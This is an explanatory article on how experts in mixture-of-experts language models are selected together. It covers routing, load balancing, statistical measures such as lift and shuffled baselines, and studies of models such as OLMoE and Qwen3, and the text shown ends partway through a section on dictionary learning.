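# Expert co-activation in mixture-of-experts language models: what it means when experts fire together

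## How a mixture-of-experts model chooses its experts

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts language model that contains experts has many of these parallel sub-networks, but only a few run on any given piece of text. Some experts run on the same piece of text more often than expected by chance, which researchers call co-activation. In a small literature, most of it from 2025 and 2026, they try to infer from these patterns what the model is doing, such as arithmetic or closing a bracket. They study open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because outsiders cannot observe which experts run in a closed model. Interpreting the patterns requires knowing how the model selects experts, because parts of its design make experts run together or separately for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

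A language model handles text as tokens, each a common word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. It represents each token with a list of numbers, a vector called the token's hidden state, which passes through a stack of layers. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model often used in this literature, has 48 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, according to the configuration values in *OMP-MoE* (2026). In each layer, attention first mixes information between tokens, so the vector for "bank" can include information from an earlier "river". Then a feed-forward network works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a large grid of learned numbers, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by another grid to return the result to the original length. Both steps add their output to the hidden state rather than overwriting it. After the last layer, the model converts the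 hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

In a conventional ("dense") model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network in a given layer. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that network with many feed-forward networks, usually smaller ones, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Models use this design for efficiency, and any interpretability of the experts is a by-product. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 6.9 billion parameters (learned numbers) but computes with only 1.3 billion of them per token. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) compared a model of this shape with a dense model of 1.3 billion parameters, and it reached the dense model's final performance with about a third of the training tokens.

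### One token through one layer

The router holds one learned vector per expert, of the same length as the hidden state. It multiplies the token's hidden state $x$ with expert $i$'s vector, number by number, and adds up the products. The sum is the score $s_i$, and a high score means, roughly, that the two vectors point in similar directions. The softmax function then turns the scores of all $N$ experts into routing weights $g_i$, shares between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Top-k selection keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores and drops the rest. Only the kept experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs $E_i(x)$, each multiplied by its routing weight:

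$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top-}k} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

The layer then adds $y$ to the hidden state.

Suppose a layer has four experts and $k = 2$, and the router computes the scores 1.0, −1.0, 2.0 and 0.5 for a token. Softmax turns these into routing weights of 0.22, 0.03, 0.61 and 0.14. Only experts 3 and 1 run, because they have the two largest weights. If expert 3 outputs the (unrealistically short) vector (1, 1) and expert 1 outputs (1, 0), the layer adds 0.61 × (1, 1) + 0.22 × (1, 0) = (0.83, 0.61) to the hidden state.

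OLMoE works this way. Other models select the experts first, then apply the softmax to the selected experts' scores only. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes this order for Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes it for the two gpt-oss models. In the example, the weights of experts 3 and 1 would become 0.73 and 0.27. The same two experts run either way, so the order doesn't affect counts of which experts run together, but it does affect comparisons of routing weights between models. A list of the selected experts would not show that expert 4, with 0.14, came close to expert 1's 0.22, or that expert 3 had nearly three times expert 1's weight.

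Each layer has its own router and experts, so expert 3 in one layer shares only a number with expert 3 in the next. Selections in different layers can still be linked, because a later router receives a hidden state that includes the outputs of earlier experts. The selection in layer 10 can therefore depend on the one in layer 5. Two experts in the same layer can also be selected together because their router vectors point in nearly the same direction, which gives them high scores on the same tokens even if their outputs are unrelated. Baidu's ERNIE team penalizes this similarity between router vectors during training, and *Function Over Form* (2026) uses that penalty as one of its baselines.

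The values of $N$ and $k$ fix how many combinations of experts a layer can form. Dai, Deng and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek built their design around this number in *DeepSeekMoE* (2024). With 16 experts and $k = 2$, there are 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four and running four times as many takes the same computation, but 64 experts with $k = 8$ allow 4,426,165,368 combinations. The DeepSeek team hoped that smaller experts would each hold narrower knowledge. Smaller experts do help, but the gains shrink quickly. Muennighoff and colleagues gained around 10% on two benchmarks by going from 8 experts to 32, and a further 1–2% by going from 32 to 64. That second step multiplies the possible combinations by more than 100,000, so most of them evidently add little.

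### Shared experts

Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's output. Dai and colleagues reasoned that tokens of all kinds need some common knowledge, and that without a shared expert to hold it, several routed experts would each learn their own copy. To test whether a routed expert could replace the shared one, they switched off the only shared expert in a trained 2-billion-parameter model and activated one more routed expert instead. The model's loss (its prediction error, where lower is better) rose from 1.808 to 2.414, a very large increase.

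That experiment shows that a model trained with a shared expert comes to depend on it, but not that a model needs one. Dai and colleagues saw gains on most benchmarks when they trained with a shared expert from the start, but Muennighoff and colleagues ran a similar comparison and got slightly worse results with one. They attributed this to lost flexibility, since selecting 4 of 32 experts allows 35,960 combinations, while one shared expert plus 3 of 31 allows 4,495. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also found no measurable gain in quality, and the model ran more slowly. Given these mixed results, some developers use shared experts and others do not.

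A shared expert always runs, whichever other experts are chosen, so its presence in a pair carries no information. In a model without one, some of the routed experts have to do the common work. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey in Chinese, describes commonly needed abilities forming among the routed experts in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have no shared expert. A routed expert with those abilities would activate alongside many others, so a frequent pair might mean only that both experts are useful for nearly everything.

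### Load balancing

Without a countermeasure, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then get most of the training, improve, and receive even more tokens. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model this way, the first layer initially sent every token to a single expert. A second expert later began to receive some, but the rest stayed largely idle while still taking up memory.

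Load balancing is training pressure against this. The usual form is an extra penalty,

$$L = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of a batch's tokens that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is that expert's average routing weight over the batch. With four experts and one selection per token, perfectly even routing gives 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1, and sending everything to one expert at full weight gives 4. Training adds the penalty to the main objective with a small multiplier, 0.01 in OLMoE. A newer method does without the penalty: it adds a bias to each expert's score at selection and keeps adjusting the bias according to how far the expert's load departs from the average. The Mellum2 team tried this in short runs, where it spread the load as well as the penalty or slightly better.

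Both methods control how often each expert runs, but not which experts run together. In the earlier example of a layer with four experts and $k = 2$, half of all tokens might go to experts 1 and 2 and the other half to experts 3 and 4. Each expert then handles half the tokens, so the load is perfectly even, but experts 1 and 3 never run together. Each expert also handles half the tokens if the tokens are spread equally over all six possible pairs. Telling these two cases apart requires counting how often each pair runs together, not just how often each expert runs.

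Balancing may also scatter a subject over many experts. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, point out that a single text mostly stays within one subject. If training enforces balance over a small batch of texts, the router has to spread tokens from a few subjects across all the experts, so an expert for law or physics is unlikely to form. One remedy is to count tokens over a much larger pool before computing the penalty. One expert can then take most of the legal text as long as the others receive enough text on other subjects. According to *Function Over Form*, this "global" version preserves the clustering of related text, and the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives expert specialisation as the reason for adopting it. So a difference in co-activation between, say, OLMoE and Qwen3 may come from the balancing method as much as from what the models have learned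 about language.

### The models in the studies

Six open-weight models supply much of the evidence.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | k | Shared experts per layer | Mixture-of-experts layers | Parameters in billions (total / active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | none | 16 | 6.9 / 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 64 | 6 | 2 | 27 | 16.4 / 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 | 26 | 15.7 / 2.4 |
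| Phi-3.5-MoE (provisional) | 16 | 2 | none | 32 | 42 / 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | none | 48 | 30.5 / 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | none | 24 | 20.9 / 3.6 |

The developers' reports for Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b match the configuration-file values listed in *OMP-MoE*. *Beyond Task-Agnostic* (2026) confirms Dai and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-MoE-16B, and *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026) gives the layer counts for OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The table omits the first layer of both DeepSeek models because it is dense. Most of the parameter counts come from *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026). None of these works covers Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, so its row is less reliable than the others.

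Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE are small models. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and uses 8 of 256 routed experts per layer, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). Its total size is 22 times that of Qwen3-30B-A3B and 97 times that of OLMoE. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a newer open model cited in *RankCast* (2026), has 397 billion parameters, judging by its name, which is 13 times as many as Qwen3-30B-A3B. It is an open question whether findings about co-activation in the small models hold for models this large.

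### From single experts to combinations

Early research on what experts do studied them one at a time. Jiang and colleagues found little sign of the expected specialization by subject in Mixtral, which has 8 experts per layer and $k = 2$. They ran text from the Pile, a large collection with labelled sources, through the model and recorded how often each expert ran in the first, a middle and the last layer. The distribution was nearly the same for research papers in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and differed slightly only for a set of synthetic mathematics problems.

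The patterns they did see were closer to the surface of the text. The word "self" in Python code often went through the same expert, and so did the spaces that indent code. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share experts. In the middle layer, consecutive tokens had the same top-ranked expert 24–28% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Other early work went further and concluded that routing depends mostly on a token's identity and position. *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (2024) partly disputed this, with evidence that words in similar contexts go to the same experts more consistently. However, the effect was markedly weaker in decoder layers, which are the only kind in the models in the table.

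*A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (Lo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines how much experts differ from one another, which reveals little about what each expert does. The study compared the experts' parameters in Mixtral, DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter model and xAI's Grok-1. It also compared their outputs by running every expert on the same tokens, including experts the router had not selected. Mixtral's experts had moderately similar parameters, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated). DeepSeek's were close to unrelated in both parameters and outputs. Grok-1's had unrelated parameters but produced very similar outputs, so judging experts by their weights alone can be misleading. In Mixtral and DeepSeek's model, the router usually selected the experts with the longest output vectors, meaning those that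 would change the hidden state most.

In the study of neurons, a unit is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Applied to experts, the first term would describe one that ran only on chemistry, and the second one that ran on both French verbs and closing brackets. Lasy and colleagues hold that experts are generally polysemantic, partly because text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions than the 8 to 128 experts in a typical layer, so each expert has to take several. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) disagree in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They find that single experts can be interpreted if one looks for narrow tasks instead of broad subjects.

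A combination of experts may be specific even if each expert alone is ambiguous. Suppose one expert runs on French verbs and closing brackets, and another runs on closing brackets and dates. A token that selects both is most probably a closing bracket. A layer of OLMoE has billions of possible combinations, more than enough to distinguish many kinds of token this way. The main reason to study experts that fire together is that their combination may identify the token more precisely than either expert does alone. However, two experts could also fire together because their router vectors are similar, or because nearly every token needs both.

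## Measuring how often experts fire together

To interpret a co-activation figure, we need to know what counts as firing together and how often the two experts would do so by chance. A rate of 60% may indicate a close link between two experts, or it may only reflect that one of them runs on 60% of all text.

### What counts as firing together

Most measurements compare experts in the same layer. In OLMoE, with 64 experts per layer and k = 8, the eight experts selected for a token form 28 pairs, so each token adds one to the counts of 28 pairs in every layer. Other measurements pair experts in different layers. *Exploiting Inter-Layer Expert Affinity for Accelerating Mixture-of-Experts Model Inference* (2024) measures how the tokens that pass through a given expert are distributed across the experts of the next layer. The aim is to reduce the data exchanged between GPUs by placing experts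 in successive layers on the same GPU if they often handle the same tokens. Figures from the two kinds of measurement are not directly comparable, because selecting one expert for a token leaves fewer places for other experts in the same layer but does not affect the number of places in other layers.

Co-activation rates depend heavily on whether experts are counted per token or per passage. *Router Prior Bias* (2026), which compares a model's routing before and after further training, counts how often two experts appear among the top k for the same token and averages over tokens. A researcher could instead keep one record per passage and mark an expert as present if it ran on at least one token, but this record becomes less informative as passages get longer. If OLMoE's routers selected experts uniformly at random, a given pair from one layer would coincide on 1.4% of tokens. In a passage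 of 20 tokens, each expert would have a 93% chance of running at least once, and both members of the pair would appear in 87% of passages. In a passage of 100 tokens, practically every expert would appear, so practically every pair would count as firing together.

Counting how many times each expert is selected in a passage, instead of only whether it is selected, avoids this saturation but still does not measure joint selection. Suppose one expert runs on Latin species names and another on the numbers in citations. Both are selected often in biology papers and rarely in novels, so their totals rise and fall together even though they never run on the same token. Passage totals can show that two experts run on the same kind of text, but only token-level counts show whether the router selected them together.

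A count of selections also ignores how much each expert contributed. In the earlier four-expert example, with routing weights of 0.22, 0.03, 0.61 and 0.14 and k = 2, the pair of experts 1 and 3 counts once, just as it would if both had a weight of 0.4. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) adds up routing weights instead of selections to relate experts to linguistic categories. A similar measure for pairs multiplies the two weights on each token and adds up the products. For experts 1 and 3 the product is 0.13. For experts 3 and 4 it is 0.09, even though expert 4 did not run, so a weighted measure has to set the weights of unselected experts to zero to describe what the model computed. Its values also depend on whether softmax comes before or after selection, which differs between models. Simple counts avoid both problems,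 and most figures in this literature are simple counts.

### Conditional rates and lift

Muennighoff and colleagues define the co-activation of two experts in OLMoE as the number of tokens that select both, divided by the number that select the first:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}}{N_i}$$

This conditional rate is the share of the tokens on which expert $i$ fires that also make expert $j$ fire. It generally changes if the two experts swap places, because the divisor changes from $N_i$ to $N_j$. *FLAME-MoE* (Kang, Yu and Xiong, 2025) uses the same definition for its own family of open models and points out this asymmetry.

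The conditional rate takes no account of how often $j$ fires anyway. Lift corrects for this by dividing the rate by $j$'s share of all $T$ tokens:

$$\text{lift}_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}/N_i}{N_j/T} = \frac{N_{ij}\,T}{N_i N_j}$$

Lift is the same whichever of the two experts comes first. A lift of 1 means that the two experts fire together as often as they would if each were selected independently at its own rate.

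Suppose a model processes 100,000 tokens. Expert $i$ fires on 1,000 of them, and expert $j$ also fires on 800 of those 1,000. How to interpret this overlap depends on how many of the 100,000 tokens $j$ fires on in total.

| | $j$ fires 10,000 times | $j$ fires 80,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Share of $i$'s tokens that also select $j$ | 80% | 80% |
| Share of $j$'s tokens that also select $i$ | 8% | 1% |
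| Joint selections expected by chance | 100 | 800 |
| Lift | 8 | 1 |

In the first case, $j$ runs on 10% of all tokens but 80% of $i$'s tokens, which calls for an explanation. In the second, $j$ runs on 80% of all tokens and 80% of $i$'s tokens. Reporting only the rate on $i$'s tokens would not distinguish the two cases.

Lift is unreliable when experts rarely fire. If two experts each fire 20 times in 100,000 tokens, chance predicts 0.004 joint selections, so a single coincidence gives a lift of 250. Herbst and colleagues faced a similar problem with single experts, since an expert that receives only a handful of tokens can look specialised by accident. They computed the score an expert would get from the same number of tokens drawn at random from its layer's overall mix, and subtracted this from the measured score. For pairs, a simple precaution is to ignore those with too few expected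 joint selections.

### Chance levels when every token uses k experts

With $E$ experts in each layer and uniform random selection, an expert in another layer runs on $k/E$ of all tokens, whatever expert $i$ does. For 64 experts and k = 8 that is 12.5%. In $i$'s own layer the chance is lower. Expert $i$ already occupies one of the $k$ places, which leaves $k-1$ places for the $E-1$ other experts:

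$$\text{same layer: } \frac{k-1}{E-1} = \frac{7}{63} = 11.1\%, \qquad \text{different layers: } \frac{k}{E} = \frac{8}{64} = 12.5\%$$

Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.89, the lift that chance alone produces within a layer. This lift falls further below 1 as $k$ shrinks. With 16 experts and $k = 2$, choosing expert $i$ leaves one slot, which each of the other 15 experts has a 6.7% chance of filling. Each expert runs on 12.5% of tokens overall, so the chance lift is 0.53. With $k = 1$, two experts in the same layer can never fire together.

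| Model | Experts per layer | k | Chance rate, same layer | Chance rate, different layers | Chance lift, same layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 11.1% | 12.5% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 7.9% | 9.4% | 0.85 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE (provisional) | 16 | 2 | 6.7% | 12.5% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 5.5% | 6.3% | 0.88 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 9.7% | 12.5% | 0.77 |

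However unevenly a router uses its experts, every token that selects $i$ also selects exactly $k-1$ other experts in the layer, so $i$'s conditional co-activation rates with all the others must add up to $k-1$. In OLMoE they add up to 7, and their average over 63 partners is always 11.1%. Because the number of experts and $k$ fix this average, only the spread of the rates around it carries information about what the model has learned.

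The average lift within a layer obeys a similar rule. If $p_i$ is the share of tokens that select $i$, the selection rates of the other experts add up to $k - p_i$. Weighting each partner by its own selection rate, $i$'s average lift is

$$\frac{k-1}{k-p_i}$$

which stays below 1 unless $i$ fires on every token. For k = 8 it lies between 0.875 and 1, and for k = 2 between 0.5 and 1. Across layers the same weighted average is exactly 1. So a lift of 0.8 is above the chance level of 0.53 for two experts in a Phi-3.5-MoE layer, but would be below average for two experts in different layers of the same model.

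### How usage limits the joint rate

Two experts' separate selection rates restrict how often they can coincide. If they fire on shares $p$ and $q$ of the tokens, their joint rate must lie between

$$\max(0,\; p+q-1) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(p,\; q)$$

The upper limit holds because two experts cannot fire together more often than the rarer one fires. The lower limit matters for experts that fire very often. If one fires on 80% of tokens and the other on 70%, they must overlap on at least 50%, because the second can fire without the first on at most 20%.

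These limits also restrict lift, which cannot exceed 1 divided by the larger of the two rates. Two experts that each fire on 90% of tokens must fire together on between 80% and 90% of them, so their lift is between 0.99 and 1.11, which is close to 1 even if they always fire together. Two experts that each fire on 1% of tokens can reach a lift of 100. Ranking pairs by lift therefore favours experts that rarely fire, while ranking by conditional rate favours pairs whose second expert fires often.

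To compress Qwen3-30B-A3B, Chakrabarti, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Mutating Expert Compression*, link its experts by normalised pointwise mutual information, which reduces the advantage of rare pairs. This measure is the logarithm of the lift divided by the negative logarithm of the joint rate. It is 0 for unrelated experts and 1 for two experts that only ever fire together, whether on 1% of tokens or on 20%. In the worked example, it is 0.43 when $j$ fires 10,000 times and 0 when $j$ fires 80,000 times.

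Their data also show why uniform selection is a poor baseline for a real model. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, the busiest 64 of the 128 experts in a layer received 94.5% of all selections on average over five layers, compared with 50% under uniform selection. Between 18 and 30 experts per layer received less than 0.01% each. If the busy half shared its selections equally, each expert in it would run on about 11.8% of tokens instead of 6.3%. Two unrelated busy experts would then fire together about three and a half times as often as under uniform selection, so nearly all pairs of busy experts would appear strongly associated when compared with the uniform level.

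Chakrabarti and colleagues caution that which experts are busy depends partly on the text, since code and mathematics use other experts. Selection rates therefore have to come from the same text as the joint counts. An expert that is rarely selected on Wikipedia can be selected often in code, and dividing its joint count in code by its rate on Wikipedia would inflate its lift.

### A shuffled baseline

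A better baseline randomises the expert selections while preserving how many times each expert was selected and keeping exactly $k$ experts per token. The selections can be written as a table with one row per token and one column per expert, with a 1 for each selection and 0 elsewhere. Each row then sums to $k$, and each column sums to the number of times that expert was selected. Shuffling must change which experts are selected together without changing any row or column total.

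Repeated swaps achieve this. Suppose token A selected experts 1 and 3, and token B selected experts 2 and 4. Exchanging experts 1 and 2 gives A experts 2 and 3, and B experts 1 and 4. This changes the pairs but keeps two experts per token and the same total for each expert. A swap is allowed only if neither token already has the expert it would receive. After enough swaps between random tokens, the table is effectively a random one with the original totals. Counting the pairs in many such tables gives an expected joint count for each pair and the range that chance produces. These expected counts already include the effect of experts competing for places, so they need no separate correction for the 0.89.

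Simpler shuffles get one of the totals wrong. Shuffling each expert's column separately preserves the expert's total, but gives some tokens three experts and others fifteen. Drawing $k$ experts at random for each token keeps the number per token fixed, but evens out the experts' totals, when in fact some experts are used far more often than others.

Two studies use the better kind of baseline for other purposes. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) compares the set of experts each token used with an alternative set of the same size whose experts are similarly busy. The alternatives fitted their tokens worse in all 18 conditions, with a median error 1.28 times that of the real sets. This shows that the router chooses sets suited to the token, but not that the experts in a set belong together, because a set of individually suitable experts would also pass the test. Huang, Tang and colleagues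 (2026), in *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts*, shuffle the top-ranked experts among the tokens of a layer, which preserves each expert's total. They use this to test whether tokens with related meanings go to the same expert, but do not apply it to their figures for pairs.

Even a proper shuffle of individual tokens treats them as independent, but tokens in the same text share a subject, and neighbouring tokens tend to share experts. A hundred occurrences of a pair in a single document are therefore weaker evidence than a hundred in different documents. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* permutes whole sentences for its significance test, and a study of pairs could likewise resample whole documents. Testing many pairs also produces false positives. A layer with 64 experts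 has 2,016 pairs, so about 20 would pass a test at the 1% level by chance alone.

The other difficulty is that two experts can have a high lift just because they handle the same kind of text. Suppose half the tokens in a collection are French and half are English, and two experts each fire on 20% of the French tokens and never on the English ones. If they fire independently within the French text, they coincide on 4% of French tokens. Over the whole collection, each fires on 10% of tokens, so chance predicts that they coincide on 1%, but they coincide on 2%, a lift of 2. Shuffling within each language would remove this effect, and shuffling among occurrences of the same word would remove the effect of shared vocabulary. The lift that remains after these stricter shuffles indicates how much needs an explanation beyond subject and wording.

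### Strong pairs in OLMoE and FLAME-MoE

Muennighoff and colleagues measured conditional rates in OLMoE on a random 0.5% of the validation data of C4, a large collection of web pages. They found no strong co-activation within a layer, with a few exceptions. Layers 7 and 15 each had several groups of two or three experts that tended to fire together. Their heat maps show only the 32 experts with the highest maximum rates in each layer, so the other half of the layer's experts have lower maximum rates than those shown.

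The clearest pair is experts 23 and 48 in layer 7, with a rate of 60%. Both often handle connecting words. Expert 23 is the top-ranked expert for 55% of occurrences of "Therefore", and expert 48 for 41% of occurrences of "Then". The 60% rate is more than five times the chance level of 11.1%, but Muennighoff and colleagues do not give the two experts' selection rates, so the lift is uncertain. It would be 4.8 if the second expert fires on 12.5% of tokens and 1.5 if it fires on 40%. The higher lift is more likely, because they found that OLMoE spreads C4 text fairly evenly over its experts.

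Kang and colleagues repeated the measurement on the largest FLAME-MoE model, which has 10.3 billion parameters and selects six routed experts per token in addition to two shared ones. The rate expected by chance is about 0.08. The highest rate was 0.38 in layer 2, 0.39 in layer 6, 0.50 in layer 12 and 0.70 in layer 18, the last layer. After a tenth of training, the highest rate in layer 18 was 0.51. Strong pairs therefore seem to develop mostly in late layers and to strengthen with training. However, each figure is the maximum of several thousand conditional rates, and a conditional rate also rises if the second expert is selected more often overall. The corresponding lifts would show whether the experts became more closely linked.

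Both teams took the low rates of most pairs as a sign that their experts are diverse, with little redundancy. This is weak evidence, because a fixed $k$ forces most pairs to have low rates in any model of this shape. An OLMoE expert's rates add up to 7, so at most 11 of its 63 partners can reach 60%. Counting joint selections also can't detect two experts that hold the same knowledge but never fire together, which can happen if the router sends some of the relevant tokens to one and the rest to the other.

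Muennighoff and colleagues also looked across layers, using only the top-ranked expert in each. Expert 27 in layer 7 and expert 57 in layer 15 handled a substantial fraction of Wikipedia tokens together. With one expert per layer, only 1.6% of the first expert's tokens would go to the second by chance. Experts in different layers do not compete for places, so the fixed $k$ does not reduce this kind of co-activation. But both experts may simply be favoured for Wikipedia text, as in the French example. The lift within that text would have to be above 1 to indicate any further link.

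### Empty pairs in Qwen3.5

Co-activation looks very different in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 256 routed experts per layer and k = 8. Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, counted how often each of the 32,640 pairs of experts in layer 14 fired together. They found that 12,677 pairs, or 38.8%, never did. Usage was also very uneven, with expert 132 firing on 67% of tokens and expert 11 on none.

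Whether 38.8% empty pairs is surprising depends on the amount of text. Each token fills only 28 of the 32,640 pairs, so a small sample leaves many empty however the router chooses experts. The sample size given with the matrix, 851, counts programs that the model wrote, which contain 244,216 tokens. With that many tokens, uniform random selection would select each pair about 210 times and leave practically none empty. Hayashi and colleagues conclude that random selection could not have produced the empty pairs. If the sample were only 851 tokens, uniform random selection would leave about 48% of pairs empty, more than the measured share.

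That conclusion holds for uniform selection, but unequal usage could explain most of the zeros without any avoidance between particular experts. An expert that never fires leaves all 255 of its pairs empty. If 55 of the 256 experts never fired, they would account for 12,540 empty pairs, nearly all the zeros. Hayashi and colleagues identify only expert 11 as unused and do not report how many unused experts there were. A figure near 55, or 21% of the layer, is plausible because Chakrabarti and colleagues found between 14% and 23% of experts almost unused in Qwen3-30B-A3B, on far more varied text.

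Another reason for caution is that all 851 programs answer one prompt, which asked for a C function to sort an array of integers. Hayashi and colleagues let the model's answer branch wherever it was uncertain about the next token, and most branches led to nearly the same program. Of the programs that compiled, 67% fell into three groups, each with identical compiled code, and 99.6% of the differences within the largest group were comments or blank lines. Near-copies mostly use the same experts at matching points, so the sample is much less varied than its 244,216 tokens suggest. If all the programs had been identical, the matrix would rest on about 287 distinct tokens, and uniform selection would leave 78% of pairs empty. The effective number of distinct tokens is unknown, but under uniform selection about 1,100 would leave the measured 38.8% of pairs empty.

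The matrix shows that a narrow text uses a small part of the layer's possible expert combinations, but it is not yet evidence that particular experts fire together less often than chance would predict. Testing that would require varied text and a shuffle that keeps the unused experts unused.

### Four router designs compared

Huang and colleagues compared co-activation under different routers in models that use 2 of 16 experts per layer. This comparison could show whether the pattern depends on the router's design. The standard router scores experts using each token's current hidden state. HyperRouter uses a second, fixed network to generate its router's parameters. RMOE passes information about earlier routing from layer to layer. MCF-MOE, their own design, also uses hidden states from earlier layers and from similar tokens nearby.

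Huang and colleagues describe the standard router's experts as co-activating almost uniformly, with values above 0.84 for all pairs. HyperRouter's values were above 0.70. RMOE had few active pairs and many unconnected experts. MCF-MOE was uneven, with high values for pairs such as experts 3 and 6 and low values for pairs such as 0 and 4. The researchers interpret the high, even values as a lack of specialization, and MCF-MOE's pattern as collaboration within groups of related experts.

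Huang and colleagues' caption describes the values as probabilities that two experts fire on the same token, but that is impossible with k = 2. Each token routed to an expert is also routed to exactly one other, so an expert's conditional rates with its 15 partners add up to 1 and average 6.7%. No expert can have a rate above 0.84 with more than one partner. The values cannot be lifts either. With k = 2, an expert's average lift reaches 0.84 only if it fires on more than 80% of tokens, and at most two experts in a layer can do so. Huang and colleagues give no formula. The values might measure how similar two experts' patterns of partners are, or how often both experts fire within a longer stretch of text, where high and nearly uniform values are expected.

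The contrast between even and uneven patterns may still be real, since the same unknown measure was presumably used for all four routers. But it does not closely match the models' performance. On Enwiki8, a set of Wikipedia text, MCF-MOE scored 1.126 bits per character (lower is better) and HyperRouter 1.141, compared with 1.293 for RMOE and 1.307 for the standard router. HyperRouter came close to the best model despite having the even co-activation that Huang and colleagues regard as a weakness.

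## Finding groups of experts across layers with dictionary learning

Counting pairs of experts is manageable within one layer, but an operation such as arithmetic might involve ten or more experts spread across the whole model. The 27 expert layers of DeepSeek-MoE-16B contain 1,728 routed experts, which form about 1.5 million pairs, 858 million triples and 370 billion groups of four. The model selects 162 of these experts for each token, which adds one to the counts of 13,041 pairs and 695,520 triples.

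There is also too little data to count large groups reliably. If the routers selected experts uniformly at random, three given experts from different layers would fire together about 500 times in 600,000 tokens, which is enough for a reliable count. Six such experts would fire together 0.4 times on average, so most groups of six would never occur and some would occur several times by coincidence. The counts would be redundant as well, since ten experts that always fire together appear as 45 frequent pairs and 120 frequent triples.

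Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Specialization through Collaboration*, use sparse dictionary learning, a technique long used in image processing, to avoid listing combinations of experts. They first described their method in an April 2025 preprint, *Unveiling Hidden Collaboration within Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*. In their motivating example, from DeepSeek-MoE-16B, expert 21 in layer 5 and expert 3 in layer 6 often fire together. Counting pairs can show that these two are linked, but not which other experts belong to the same group.

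### From routing weights to expert groups

The method starts from an expert activation matrix $X$, a table with one row per expert and one column per piece of text. Each entry is the routing weight that the expert received on that text. For DeepSeek-MoE-16B the table has 1,728 rows, because it includes all layers and leaves out the shared experts. Dictionary learning approximates this table by the product of two others:

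$$X \approx DR$$

Each column of $D$ is an atom, which assigns a weight to every expert in the model. The experts with large weights in the same column form an expert group. Each entry of $R$ gives how strongly one atom contributes to one piece of text. $R$ is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero, so a few atoms account for each piece of text. An optimisation procedure adjusts $D$ and $R$ until their product is close to $X$, so nobody has to specify the groups in advance.

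Suppose experts 1 and 2 are in one layer and experts 3 and 4 in a later one. Three tokens give them these routing weights, with the rest going to experts outside the table:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Expert 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Expert 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Expert 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Two atoms reproduce this table exactly:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 & 0.3 \\ 0 & 0.8 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

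The first atom joins experts 1 and 3, and the second joins experts 2, 3 and 4. Token A uses only the first atom, at strength 0.6, and token B uses only the second, at 0.8. Token C uses both, so expert 3's weight there is 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. Because groups can overlap, as these do at expert 3, a polysemantic expert can belong to a different group for each of its roles.

### Keeping the number of groups small

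Many different choices of $D$ and $R$ can reproduce the same $X$ about equally well, so the method needs a reason to choose among them. Tang and colleagues take theirs from Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation*, a paper from an overlapping team that minimises

$$\|X - DR\|_F^2 \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i,j} |r_{ij}| \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \max_j |r_{ij}|$$

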